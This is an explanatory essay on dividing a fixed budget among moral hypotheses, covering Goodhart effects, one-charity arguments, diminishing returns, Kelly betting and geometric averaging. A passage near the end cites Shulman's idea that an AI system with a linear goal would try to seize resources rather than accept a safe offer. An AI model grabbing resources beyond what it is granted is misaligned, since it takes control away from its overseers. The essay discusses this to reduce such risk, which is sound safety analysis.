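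Demski's rough conclusion was that the true utility function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. If every hypothesis is scaled from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w, the best outcome for the true hypothesis has a mixture utility of at least w, and an outcome that scores 0 on it has a mixture utility of at most 1 − w. So when w is above one half, the optimizer never chooses an outcome that scores 0 on the true hypothesis. The outcome it chooses scores at least (2w − 1)/w on that hypothesis, which is one-third when w is 0.6.

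A true hypothesis with credence below one half has no such guarantee. Suppose it has a credence of 0.4 and six false hypotheses have 0.1 each. If all seven need separate spending and have equal value per unit, the true one has the largest product of credence and value per unit, so it gets the whole budget. But if a single use of the money fully satisfies all six false hypotheses, that use has a mixture utility of 0.6 and the true hypothesis gets nothing. Demski worried that a powerful optimizer, searching a huge space of outcomes, would be good at finding such uses. He expected the worst case to be rare, though, because hypotheses that gained credence by fitting the same human judgements should largely agree.

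A comment on *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example in which a linear proxy does harm. True value is x + 2y, but the agent knows only about x, and x and y share a budget of 20 units. The agent starts with x = 2 and y = 10, for a true value of 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the budget and brings the true value to 30. After that, more x means less y, and at x = 20 and y = 0 the true value is 20, lower than at the start. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in x + 2y and 0.6 in x alone maximizes x + 0.8y, so it still ends up at x = 20. With any credence above one half in x + 2y, it would choose y = 20, for a true value of 40.

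Armstrong replied in the comments to Demski's post that the one-half threshold is correct only if the true utility function is "roughly linear in resources". If losing some key ingredient of value would be a disaster, and a modest amount of resources prevents it, the optimizer will spend that amount even on a hypothesis with a low weight. His robot likewise keeps returning to both squares when each has mildly diminishing returns. This requires a utility curve that is steep near zero. Under a convex hypothesis, losing the first few of 100 units also reduces utility steeply, but that doesn't help the hypothesis get a share at a credence of 0.4.

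Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows how much the linearity assumption matters. An agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that people also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which ones. Armstrong assumed diminishing returns, so the agent invests in both the known and the uncertain variables. If he had assumed linear returns, a unit in a known variable would have been worth ten times a unit in an uncertain one, and the agent would have neglected 100 things that people care about.

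Demski accepted that some further assumption was necessary, but he preferred to look for one in how a system learns its hypotheses rather than in facts about resources. He also noted that a rule that multiplies the utilities together, with the weights as exponents, would never sacrifice one hypothesis completely. Armstrong's later *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* defends the weighted sum against more cautious rules, arguing that any good argument for caution can be built into the candidate utilities. On his view, people who dislike giving one hypothesis the whole budget are noticing that their own values are not linear. That is plausible for many human values, but it helps only if the designers can write down the curvature, and Demski doubted that any explicit model would capture human uncertainty that well.

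### One charity for a small donor

The same result has a longer history in charitable giving. In *Giving your all*, a *Slate* column, Landsburg (1997) argued that donors who care only about the recipients should give all their donations to one charity. His argument does not require linear values, only that the good charities do is a smooth function of their funds. A small gift changes those funds so little that the function is almost a straight line over that range, so the donor should pick the charity with the steepest line.

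If a charity has $100 million and the good it does grows with the square root of its funds, a gift of $100 lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.00005 per cent. Unless the next dollar would do almost exactly as much good at two charities, the gift cannot change which of them is the better choice. Small donors can therefore still do best by giving everything to one charity, even if their hypotheses are strongly concave. The trustees in the standing example are in a different position because the score runs from 0 to 1 over their own 100 units, and nobody else is funding the same work.

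Landsburg asked readers to suppose they plan to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, and then learn that someone else is giving $100 to CARE. If that gift would not persuade them to skip CARE, their own gift today should not persuade them to switch away from CARE tomorrow. Landsburg suspected that people who split their gifts want the satisfaction of having supported many causes. Splitting is common, as Econlib (2008) notes in its summary of the argument.

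Being unsure which charity is best does not justify splitting donations. *The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof of Landsburg's result, includes every kind of uncertainty in the function the donor maximizes, even uncertainty about the donor's own preferences, and this tends to make the function smoother. The proof fails when the gift is large relative to the charity, or when a charity needs a definite sum to reach a goal and the donor can predict that threshold. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also concludes that giving to one charity is best in simple cases, and rejects risk aversion when other people's welfare is at stake. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* disputes this and defends splitting as a reasonable response to risk.

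Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, disputed a different premise, that the total donated is fixed. He knew nobody who gave that way. If a second charity's appeal draws out money that would otherwise have gone on dinner, the second gift takes nothing from the first charity. Landsburg could reply that the extra money would also do more good at the first charity, and he would be right unless the donor would give it only to the second. The trustees cannot use Salmon's defence because their 100 units are already set aside.

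Even if each donor gives to only one cause, total giving can be spread across several. If 1,000 donors with equal budgets weigh the evidence separately, and 600 of them give everything to help people and the other 400 to help animals, the money splits 60 to 40 although none of them has hedged.

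## Diminishing returns: when a split is optimal and when it is not

With linear hypotheses the whole budget goes to one cause, because the hundredth unit there does as much good as the first. If each unit does less good than the one before, then after enough spending on the leading cause, the next unit may do more good in the other. The budget may run out before that point, so diminishing returns do not always produce a split.

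### The marginal condition

Suppose the trustees are considering an allocation that gives something to both hypotheses. Moving a tiny amount ε from B to A changes the mixture utility by about

ε × (0.6 × a′ − 0.4 × b′),

where a′ and b′ are the marginal values of A and B at the amounts they now receive. If the bracket is positive, the trustees should make the move, and if it is negative they should move money the other way. At the best allocation it must be zero. If B has nothing, money can only move towards it, so the trustees need only check that 0.4 × b′ is no higher than 0.6 × a′.

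The same reasoning works for any number of hypotheses. At the best allocation, credence times marginal value equals the same number λ for every hypothesis that gets some of the budget, and is at most λ for every hypothesis that gets none. One more unit of budget would add about λ to the mixture utility.

*A survey on the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (Patriksson, 2006) traces the rule to Hermann Gossen, a Prussian civil servant. In 1854 Gossen advised anyone short of time to stop each pleasure once its intensity had fallen to the level of the others. Mathematicians call the rule Gibbs' Lemma, after the physicist Willard Gibbs, whose account of chemical equilibrium has the same form.

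An allocation that satisfies the condition is the best one if the utilities are concave, but it can be the worst if they are convex. With the squared utilities from the first section, giving 40 units to A and 60 to B satisfies the condition exactly and scores 0.24, less than any other division.

A search for a lost object illustrates the rule under ordinary uncertainty. Bernard Koopman studied such problems for the US Navy during its hunt for enemy vessels in the Atlantic, and his paper *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) treats the general question of dividing limited effort between two tasks. Suppose the object is in box A with probability 0.6 and in box B with probability 0.4, and each hour spent searching the right box has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A searcher with 40 hours or fewer should look only in A. After 40 fruitless hours there, the object is about equally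 likely to be in either box, so the searcher should divide any further time evenly. A searcher with 100 hours should therefore plan to spend about 70 on A and 30 on B.

### Concave hypotheses that still leave one with nothing

Now let both of the trustees' hypotheses value x units at ln(1 + x/s), where s is the scale at which returns diminish. The marginal value is 1/(s + x), which has halved by the time x reaches s. Putting both utilities on the 0-to-1 scale divides them by the same number, so it does not affect the split. The marginal condition is

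0.6/(s + x) = 0.4/(s + 100 − x),

which gives x = 60 + 0.2s units for A, or 100 if the formula gives more than that.

| Scale s | Marginal value at 100 units, relative to 0 units | Best allocation, A/B | Its mixture utility | Mixture utility of 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75% | 100/0 | 0.600 | 0.554 |
| 200 | 67% | 100/0 | 0.600 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 33% | 70/30 | 0.649 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 9% | 62/38 | 0.756 | 0.755 |

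B gets nothing in the first two rows, even though both hypotheses are strictly concave in every row. At s = 300 the last unit given to A is worth 0.6/400 = 0.0015, and the first unit given to B would be worth 0.4/300 = 0.0013. At s = 200 both figures are 0.002, so this is the threshold below which B gets a share. When the two hypotheses have the same shape, B gets a share only if spending the whole budget on A would push A's marginal value below two-thirds (the ratio of the credences) of its starting value. Clark (1964), in *An Investigation of Solutions to Allocation Problems*, proves more generally that under strictly concave returns an activity receives something if and only if its marginal value at zero is above the common level λ.

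One can also find the split by allocating the money gradually. A alone receives the first s/2 units, and every unit after that is divided 60 to 40. At s = 50, A gets the first 25 units and 45 of the remaining 75, for a total of 70. Engineers solve the same kind of problem when they assign power to communication channels whose rates depend on the logarithm of the power. They call the method water-filling, and *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, formulates it as a convex optimization problem.

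At s = 300, then, B gets nothing until the budget passes 150 units, and with any smaller budget the trustees should act as if values were linear. Whether to split depends on the size of the budget relative to s, much as in Landsburg's argument about small donors. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, a post about combining charitable interventions, also treats small donors' returns as roughly constant and seeks a reason to diversify other than diminishing returns.

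Even weak curvature makes the allocation change gradually around a credence of one half instead of jumping. At s = 300, a split is optimal for any credence in A between about 0.43 and 0.57. Trustees with a credence of 0.501 should give A about 51 units, whereas trustees with linear utility would give it all 100. Raising the credence from 0.499 to 0.501 therefore moves 1.4 units instead of the whole budget.

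A puzzle from a mathematics olympiad suggests that people find it hard to see when a split is optimal. Two cups each hold one unit of tea, one at 80 per cent strength and the other at 25. The drinker divides one unit of hot water between the cups in any way, then takes out of each cup as much as was poured in. According to *Water Puzzle and Marginal Utility Optimization* (Malinovsky and Sonin, 2024), every contestant and most of the organizing mathematicians wrongly judged that pouring all the water into the strong cup would give the strongest tea. That gives tea at 40 per cent, while pouring about 8 per cent of the water into the weak cup and the rest into the strong one gives 40.2.

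Pouring an amount x of water into a cup of strength a yields ax/(1 + x) of tea, which is concave in x and has a marginal value of a at zero. Malinovsky and Sonin show that when one unit of water is divided between two cups, the weaker should get some only if it has more than a quarter of the other's strength. A 25 per cent cup would therefore get some water if paired with either an 80 per cent cup or a 40 per cent cup. It gets none when all three are available, because the two stronger cups then divide the water about 76 to 24, and the marginal value of water in each is 0.259, just above the 0.25 in the weakest cup. Similarly, trustees who start to take a third hypothesis seriously may have to stop funding one of the first two, even if they think the relative likelihood of those two is unchanged.

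### What guarantees every hypothesis a share

Any hypothesis with positive credence is certain to receive some resources if its marginal value grows without limit as its resources approach zero and the other hypotheses' marginal values stay finite at the amounts they hold. Unlimited marginal value near zero is one of the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions economists use about the shape of utility functions. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, explain the conditions with bread: more is always better, each new piece adds less, the value of an extra piece approaches zero as the amount of bread grows without limit, and the first piece is worth a huge amount to someone with none.

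The square-root utility meets the condition, but ln(1 + x/s) does not, because its marginal value at zero is finite (1/s). Suppose both hypotheses have square-root utilities and A holds all 100 units. Moving a hundredth of a unit to B then lowers A's contribution to the mixture utility by 0.00003 and raises B's by 0.004. The best split is 69 to 31. If A's utility is linear and only B's is a square root, the guarantee still holds, and the best split is 89 to 11.

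A positive share can still be very small. With square-root utilities, the shares are proportional to the squares of the credences, so at a credence of 0.01, B would receive about 0.01 of the 100 units. The size of each share depends on the whole utility curve. In the special case of the plain logarithm, ln x, each share equals the credence.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the idea to training language models. Developers often have one model score answers for helpfulness and another score them for harmlessness, then train on the sum, so an answer's helpfulness can offset its danger. They instead used a logarithm to flatten the harmlessness score above a threshold and doubled its slope below. They trained a small Gemma model this way and compared it with one trained on the plain sum, with a larger model as judge. Excluding ties, the new model won 75 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness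 and 52 per cent on helpfulness.

Removing the logarithm changed the results only slightly, whereas removing the extra penalty caused a severe drop in helpfulness because the model began to dodge questions. The slope below the threshold is finite, so the scheme does not meet the Inada condition at the bottom. A large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a bad harmlessness score, although below the threshold it takes twice the usual gain to offset each point of harmlessness lost.

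### The robot that keeps going back

A less likely hypothesis can also receive part of the budget because the marginal value of spending on the more likely one falls towards zero as that spending grows. If utility is ln(1 + x/s), every hypothesis with positive credence receives a share once the budget is large enough. Splitting is optimal only if the budget exceeds 0.5s when the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, or 98s when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

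Armstrong applied this to his robot with two squares. For each turn in the right place, the robot earns 1/(log n + 1) points instead of a full point, where n is the number of turns it has already spent there. The reward is 1 when n is 1, about 0.30 when n is 10 and about 0.13 when n is 1,000. Armstrong calls these returns almost linear, especially for large n. He also added a small chance that the experiment ends after each turn. Without it, the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right, and no policy would be best. After this change, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, for any positive credences.

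That result is weaker than it sounds. If the robot's credence in the left square is 99 per cent, a first turn on the right has an expected value of 0.01, and each turn on the left has a higher expected value than that for about 10⁴² turns. The robot will eventually cross over, but no real experiment would last long enough to observe it.

Armstrong concluded from the example that "it's because [human values] are not linear that we fear Goodhart." If people's values were linear, and the candidate goals had fair credences and a common scale, he thinks we would have nothing to fear from an agent that puts everything into one goal. But people do not regard a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun as equivalent to an ideal one. He expects that if two small changes together leave a world as good as before, making both a million times larger would typically leave it much worse.

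This is a good explanation of why the original robot seems wrong, but diminishing returns in each good don't fully explain the friendship case. If fun and friendship each counted as ln(1 + x/s) and their values were added, enough friendship would make up for having no fun. People who reject that trade seem to think that the value of each good depends on having the other.

### A thousand things people might care about

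Armstrong's most detailed example, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, gives an agent 1,000 units to invest across five variables known to matter and 1,000 uncertain ones, of which 100 matter. Each variable's value is the square root of the investment in it. An agent that maximises the mean of the five known variables puts 200 units into each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero.

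Armstrong then changes the target to the mean of all 105 variables that people care about. The agent cannot compute this mean, but it can compute its expected value, in which each uncertain variable counts for a tenth as much as a known one. By the marginal condition, a known variable should get 100 times the investment of an uncertain one. Each known variable therefore gets about 67 units and each uncertain one about 0.67, giving values of 8.2 and 0.82. Together, the thousand uncertain variables take two-thirds of the budget.

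To make the case harder, Armstrong made between 1 and 99 of the uncertain variables "stiff", so that they need 40 times the investment to reach the same value. Because of the square root, the agent still raises these above zero, but so slightly that it is of little use if people care about one of them. Armstrong found this unsatisfactory because the stiff variables are very likely to include things that matter.

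His remedy was to make the target the *lowest* value among the 105 variables. The agent then raises the known variables and the ordinary uncertain ones to the same level. If only a few variables are stiff, it mostly gambles that people do not care about them. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that none of them matters is about 1.4 per cent, and the agent protects all 1,005 variables. Even with no stiff variables, this caution would leave the five known ones at about 1 instead of 8, and each additional stiff variable lowers the level further. Armstrong thought this much closer to what people would want. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he described the best utility function as a smoothed minimum over some of the features of the world, which would permit more trade-offs than a strict minimum.

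The model assumes that the agent has a complete list of variables and that people want all of them to be as high as possible. Armstrong acknowledged that real agents would have neither advantage. When commenters asked about people who exploit the agent's spending and about values that change over time, he answered that the model does not deal with either.

### Getting the curve right

Armstrong wrote the diminishing returns into both examples by hand. A system that learns what people want would also have to learn the shape of the diminishing returns, and Armstrong made this one of his four conditions for not worrying unduly about Goodhart effects. A commenter objected that the exact shape might be hard to infer, and that if an agent averaged over several possible shapes, the ones that diminish most slowly would dominate. Armstrong suggested rescaling those.

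Suppose the trustees think each hypothesis is equally likely to value x units at x or at √x. At 100 units the linear version is worth 100 and the square root only 10, so the linear version mostly determines the average, and the best split is about 99 to 1. If the trustees first rescale both versions to run from 0 to 1 over the budget, the best split is about 85 to 15. If they were sure of the square root, it would be 69 to 31. Rescaling solves most of the commenter's problem, but the best split still depends heavily on how likely the trustees think each shape is.

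In this example, assuming too much curvature is safer than assuming too little. If s is 10 and the trustees believe it is 300, they give everything to A and score 0.60 instead of 0.76. If s is 300 and they believe it is 10, they divide the money 62 to 38 and score 0.56 instead of 0.60.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong sorts variables into those whose value is roughly linear, those that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that would be disastrous if they went negative. An agent that misjudges how many variables in a group matter will usually do little harm, because the error only rescales part of its utility. But an agent that puts a necessary variable in the linear group may give it up entirely in exchange for more of something else.

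## Logarithmic values and Kelly betting: shares equal to credences

So far the best split has depended on how quickly value levels off: 69 to 31 when both hypotheses are square roots, 70 to 30 when both are ln(1 + x/50). The plain logarithm gives the proportional allocation exactly. If A values x units at ln x and B values the rest at ln(100 − x), the mixture utility is

U(x) = 0.6 × ln x + 0.4 × ln(100 − x).

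The marginal value of ln x is 1/x, so the marginal condition is 0.6/x = 0.4/(100 − x), which gives x = 60. With more hypotheses, credence divided by units must be the same for all of them, so each gets units in proportion to its credence.

Small departures from a 60/40 split lower the mixture utility only slightly, but large ones lower it a lot. An even split lowers it by 0.02, as much as discarding 2 of the 100 units and dividing the other 98 in a 60/40 ratio. A 99/1 split is as bad as discarding 69 units and dividing the other 31 in that ratio.

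Logarithmic hypotheses do not fit the 0-to-1 scale, because ln 0 is minus infinity. The formula above uses a different common scale, on which doubling the resources for people if A is true is worth as much as doubling the resources for animals if B is true.

### Productivity and stakes

Suppose a new method lets each unit help ten times as many animals. B's utility becomes ln(10 × (100 − x)) = ln 10 + ln(100 − x). The extra ln 10 is the same for every allocation, so the trustees should still choose 60/40. Each unit now does ten times as much for animals, but the animals already have ten times as much, so a given improvement is worth a tenth of what it was. A shopper who spends a fixed fraction of income on each good, whatever the prices, behaves the same way. If the hypotheses were linear, the trustees should respond to the new method by moving the whole budget to animals.

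Scaling up B's utility does change the best split. If the trustees decide that a doubling for animals matters twice as much as a doubling for people, the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, and the best split is about 43 to 57. Logarithmic values therefore protect only partially against fanaticism. A hypothesis with a credence of 0.01 gets 1 unit, however productive its cause is, if its doublings count the same as those of its rivals. If its doublings count a thousand times as much, it gets 91 units.

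### Other curvatures

The logarithm belongs to a family of utility functions with a single parameter g, the curvature. For g other than 1, the utility of x units is x^(1−g)/(1−g), and as g approaches 1 it behaves like the logarithm. The marginal value is x^(−g), so doubling the resources divides it by 2^g. Under the marginal condition, each hypothesis's share is therefore proportional to its credence raised to the power 1/g.

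For the trustees, the ratio of A's share to B's is 1.5^(1/g). The table also covers the case where each unit does twice as much good for animals as for people and where the same amount of good has the same utility under both hypotheses.

| Curvature g | Best split, A/B | Best split if B's units do twice as much | Sure amount as good as an even chance of 1 or 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 10/90 | 47 |
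| 0.5 | 69/31 | 53/47 | 30 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 10 |
| 2 | 55/45 | 63/37 | 2 |
| 10 | 51/49 | 66/34 | 1.1 |

As g approaches 0, the utilities become linear and the split approaches giving everything to one hypothesis. As g grows, the trustees care more about whichever hypothesis has less, so they move towards giving both the same amount of good. The shares then approach equality if the units are equally productive, and two-thirds for A if B's units do twice as much good. Greater productivity raises B's share when g is below 1 and lowers it when g is above 1. In general, each hypothesis's share is proportional to credence^(1/g) × productivity^((1−g)/g). *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) proves this formula for bets on a horse race, where the odds take the place of productivity.

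Trustees can use the last column to find g. For example, someone who thinks that 10 units for certain are about as good as a coin flip between 1 unit and 100 has roughly logarithmic values.

The logarithm is also the only member of the family for which B's share does not depend on how finely the trustees divide the other hypotheses. Suppose A again turns out to be two hypotheses with a credence of 0.3 each, but each now needs separate spending. With logarithmic values, B still gets 40 units. At g = 0.5 its share rises from 31 to 47, and at g = 2 it falls from 45 to 37.

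### Kelly's gambler

Gamblers and investors know the rule "shares equal to probabilities" from John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Kelly considered a gambler who bets on a long series of independent events. Before each event, the gambler spreads all his wealth over the possible outcomes, using the same fractions every time. Only one outcome can happen, and he loses what he bet on the others.

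Take a race between two horses, one of which wins 60 per cent of the time, and a bookmaker who pays two dollars for each dollar on the winner. If the gambler puts a fraction b on the favourite, each win multiplies his wealth by 2b and each loss by 2(1 − b). Over many races the favourite wins about 60 per cent of them, so the logarithm of his wealth grows by about

0.6 × ln(2b) + 0.4 × ln(2(1 − b))

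per race. Apart from a constant, this is the trustees' formula, and the best b is 0.6. Since 40 of every 100 dollars on the favourite cancel the 40 on the other horse, the gambler could simply bet 20 dollars on the favourite and keep 80.

His wealth then grows by about 2 per cent a race, and after 100 races with 60 wins he has 7.5 times what he started with. A gambler who stakes everything on the favourite each time has an expected wealth of about 83 million times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the case where the favourite wins all 100 races, which has a probability of less than one in 10²².

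The odds, like the animals' productivity, add only a constant to the expected logarithm, so the gambler, as Kelly found, "ignores the posted odds". This holds only if the bookmaker takes no cut. Otherwise the gambler should keep back some cash, and the odds affect both how much to keep and how to bet.

| | Kelly's gambler | Trustees with logarithmic hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| What they divide | All their wealth, before every race | 100 units, once |
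| When a share pays off | If its horse wins | If its hypothesis is true |
| Weights | Chances of winning | Credences |
| Source of the logarithm | Winnings multiply from race to race | Each doubling of resources adds the same value |
| Best shares | 60/40 | 60/40 |

The two problems have the same solution for different reasons. Kelly wrote that the gambler's use of the logarithm has "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". The gambler uses it because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, to which the law of large numbers applies. Kelly's conclusion changes if the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The gambler should then put the whole dollar on whichever outcome has the highest expected return, and in the long run he will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who bets it differently.

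The trustees are even further from Kelly's conditions than the gambler with a weekly dollar. Money they spend on animals does not come back multiplied to be divided again. Nor do they face a long series in which A is true 60 per cent of the time. A foundation that spent 100 units a year for fifty years, and always backed the same hypothesis, would be right in all fifty years or wrong in all fifty. The trustees therefore can't justify the logarithm by appealing to growth, and have to defend it as a claim about value, as Bernoulli did with his argument about the rich man and the pauper.

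Because ln 0 is minus infinity, on a logarithmic hypothesis a thousandth of a unit for certain is better than 100 units with a one-in-a-billion chance of nothing. That violates the continuity axiom, and few people who care about a cause would accept it. The hypothesis seems more reasonable when applied to the total a cause receives from all donors, since that total is very unlikely to be zero. But the proportional rule then applies to the total too. If other donors already spend 50 units on each cause, the total is 200 units and its best division is 120 to 80, so the trustees should give 70 and 30. If others spend 300 on each, the best division of the 700 units is 420 to 280. A needs 120 more and the trustees have only 100, so they should give all 100 to A.

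### Samuelson's objection

Even in betting, the logarithm is not the right choice for everyone. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best strategy depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. The economist Paul Samuelson made this the centre of a long dispute. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, grants that the logarithmic strategy is virtually certain to end up ahead in a long sequence, but points out that it need not have the highest expected utility, or even come close.

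The power utilities show why. If the races are independent and the gambler always uses the same fractions, expected utility after 100 races is the expected utility of one race raised to the 100th power, apart from a constant factor. The fractions that are best for one race are therefore best for any number of races. A gambler with g = 0.5 should split wealth 69 to 31, for a net bet of 38 per cent on the favourite, while one with g = 2 should make a net bet of 10 per cent. Neither should move towards Kelly's 20 per cent as the number of races grows.

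After 100 races, the gambler who bets 20 per cent has about an 82 per cent chance of being ahead of the one who bets 38 per cent. But someone with g = 0.5 values the bolder strategy as much as a sure fiftyfold gain, and Kelly's only as much as a sure twentyfold gain. The bolder gambler is therefore not making a mistake, despite usually ending up behind. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, writes that the logarithmic bettor will very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

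Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain where the difference comes from in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over a long horizon, the expected utility of an investor with a power utility depends almost entirely on unusual runs of luck, better than average if g is below 1 and worse if it is above. The investor in effect follows Kelly's rule for distorted probabilities. In the two-horse race, the gambler with g = 0.5 bets as though the favourite won 69 per cent of races. The chance that it wins that often over 1,000 races is about one in a billion, yet such runs supply most of the gambler's expected utility. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether this is reasonable, though they mention a philosopher who regards people guided by tiny chances of enormous rewards as fanatics. Kelly's supporters could use this view to argue for betting less boldly, but it gives them no reason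 to think that g must be exactly 1.

William Ziemba, a finance professor who taught and used Kelly's method, accepted that Samuelson was right in theory. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, replies that Kelly's supporters never claimed to maximize every utility function, and that the method is still useful to investors who understand its risks. He simulated those risks in 1,000 trials, in each of which an investor with $1,000 made 700 bets, every one with an expected profit of 14 per cent. With Kelly's fractions, 166 trials ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum, but the worst ended with $18. When the investor bet half as much, the worst trial ended with $145, and only one ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum.

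Power-utility shares can also come from aiming for a target rate of return, rather than from a taste for risk. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, find the bets that give the best chance of reaching a chosen rate of return after a limited number of races. These bets blend the true probabilities with the bookmaker's odds, and they match the best bets under power utility for some value of g. The result puts the two sides of the debate in one mathematical framework, but the gambler still has to choose the target, which determines g.

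### Averaging utilities geometrically

The researcher Scott Garrabrant defends proportional shares without relying on repeated bets or on diminishing returns. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, gathers a group of methods, Kelly betting among them, that maximize a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. For the trustees this means replacing 0.6a + 0.4b with

a^0.6 × b^0.4.

The logarithm of this expression is 0.6 × ln a + 0.4 × ln b, so the best split is 60/40 if both hypotheses are linear or both are square roots. The weighted Nash product from bargaining theory gives the same split. Giving everything to A scores zero, because B's score of 0 makes the product zero.

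The justification for Kelly betting is a kind of fairness inside a single agent. The 2025 post *unpacking geometric rationality* considers someone with $100 and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On Garrabrant's view, each predicted outcome owns a share of the money in proportion to its probability. The heads share of $60 is bet on heads and the tails share of $40 on tails, and the two bets mostly cancel, leaving $20 on heads. This is the Kelly bet, and the reasoning applies equally to a single coin toss.

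Geometric averaging also makes the exchange rate between hypotheses unnecessary, since doubling every number in b multiplies the product by 2^0.4 and doesn't change the choice. But the zero points now matter, as they did not in the weighted sum. If B's zero is a state in which animals also lose 10 units that they get from elsewhere, b is proportional to 110 − x, and the best split is 66 to 34. If B's zero is a state in which they already have 10 of the trustees' units, the best split is 54 to 46. *unpacking geometric rationality* lists this dependence on zero points among the open problems, along with negative utilities, since two negative numbers have a positive product. Another problem is that the result can depend on whether all the members bargain at once or two groups each combine their members' utilities geometrically and then bargain with each other.

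Garrabrant accepts that geometric averaging violates the independence axiom, which means that adding a chance of a third option can change which of two options is better. His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Suppose Bob rates Atlanta 1, Boston 4 and California 10, while Alice rates Atlanta 3 and the other two 1 each. Multiplying their ratings gives 3 for Atlanta and 4 for Boston, so the couple prefers Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job that would take them to California, and they must choose where to live if he doesn't get it. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob's expected rating is 8.2 and Alice's is 1.4, and the product is about 11.5. With Boston as the fallback, their expected ratings are 8.8 and 1, and the product is 8.8. The couple now prefers Atlanta, because the chance of California already gives Bob a high expected rating.

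A bookmaker might try to exploit this by waiting until the job falls through and then charging the couple a small fee to switch to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they should refuse and keep to the plan they made when California was still possible. They avoid the loss, but only by letting their choice depend on something that can no longer happen. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom against the standard objection that some apparently rational preferences violate it. The best-known case is the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle, in which many people put a value on certainty that no expected-utility function can reproduce.

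The trustees have to decide whether fairness between hypotheses is worth having. If both hypotheses are linear, the proportional allocation lowers the trustees' expected score by 0.08. In the couple's case, the sacrifice is for Alice, who will have to live in Boston. The hypothesis that only animal welfare counts is not a person, so giving it nothing does not wrong it. If it is true, animals lose out, but the weighted sum already includes that loss in full, multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis is true.

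## Bounded and satiable values: how little it takes to satisfy them

Under a logarithmic hypothesis, more money always adds value, since going from 50 units to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 2. Many ordinary wants are easier to satisfy. For example, someone who has just had a good dinner gains very little from a second one. Values are resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost fully, and resource-insatiable otherwise. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Nick Bostrom (2014) gives hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering, as an example of an insatiable view. On that view, another happy mind adds the same value whether 10 or 10 billion already exist.

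Bostrom cites Carl Shulman for the idea. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if developers cannot make AI systems robustly safe, they might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. Suppose a system can either accept 1 unit for certain or try to seize 100 units, with an even chance of getting nothing. If its goal is linear, the attempt is worth 50 units to it, so it should refuse the offer. If 1 unit satisfies it completely, the attempt is worth half as much as the offer, so it should accept. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to human hunger.

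A bounded value may not be satiable in practice, because the available resources may be too small to get near its upper limit. For example, the function 1 − e^(−x/10,000) never exceeds 1, but the hundredth unit adds 99 per cent as much as the first, so trustees with 100 units should treat it as linear. A government with 100,000 units could easily satisfy the same value.

### Filling the satiable hypothesis first

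Suppose that A is still linear but T units are enough to satisfy B completely. For example, the trustees might think that the only thing they can do for animals is close a particular cruel industry, which costs T units. On the 0-to-1 scale, each unit adds 1/T to B's score until B has T units, and nothing after that. With a credence of 0.4 in B, each of those units adds 0.4/T to the mixture utility, compared with 0.006 for a unit given to A. If T is below 66.7, 0.4/T is more than 0.006, so B should get its T units before A gets anything. A then gets the rest, and the mixture utility is 1 − 0.006T.

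| Units that satisfy B (T) | Best allocation, A/B | Score on A | Score on B | Mixture utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99/1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 90/10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.940 |
| 50 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.700 |
| 66 | 34/66 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 67 | 100/0 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Between the last two rows, the cost rises by one unit and the amount going to animals falls by 66 units. The mixture utility hardly changes, as was also the case when the favored linear hypothesis switched near a credence of one half.

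If the credence in B is p, the condition becomes T < 100 × p/(1 − p). At a credence of 0.01, B still comes first if T is below about 1 unit, and at 0.001 if T is below about 0.1. Trustees who are 99 per cent sure that animals do not matter should still close the industry if that takes less than about 1 per cent of their budget.

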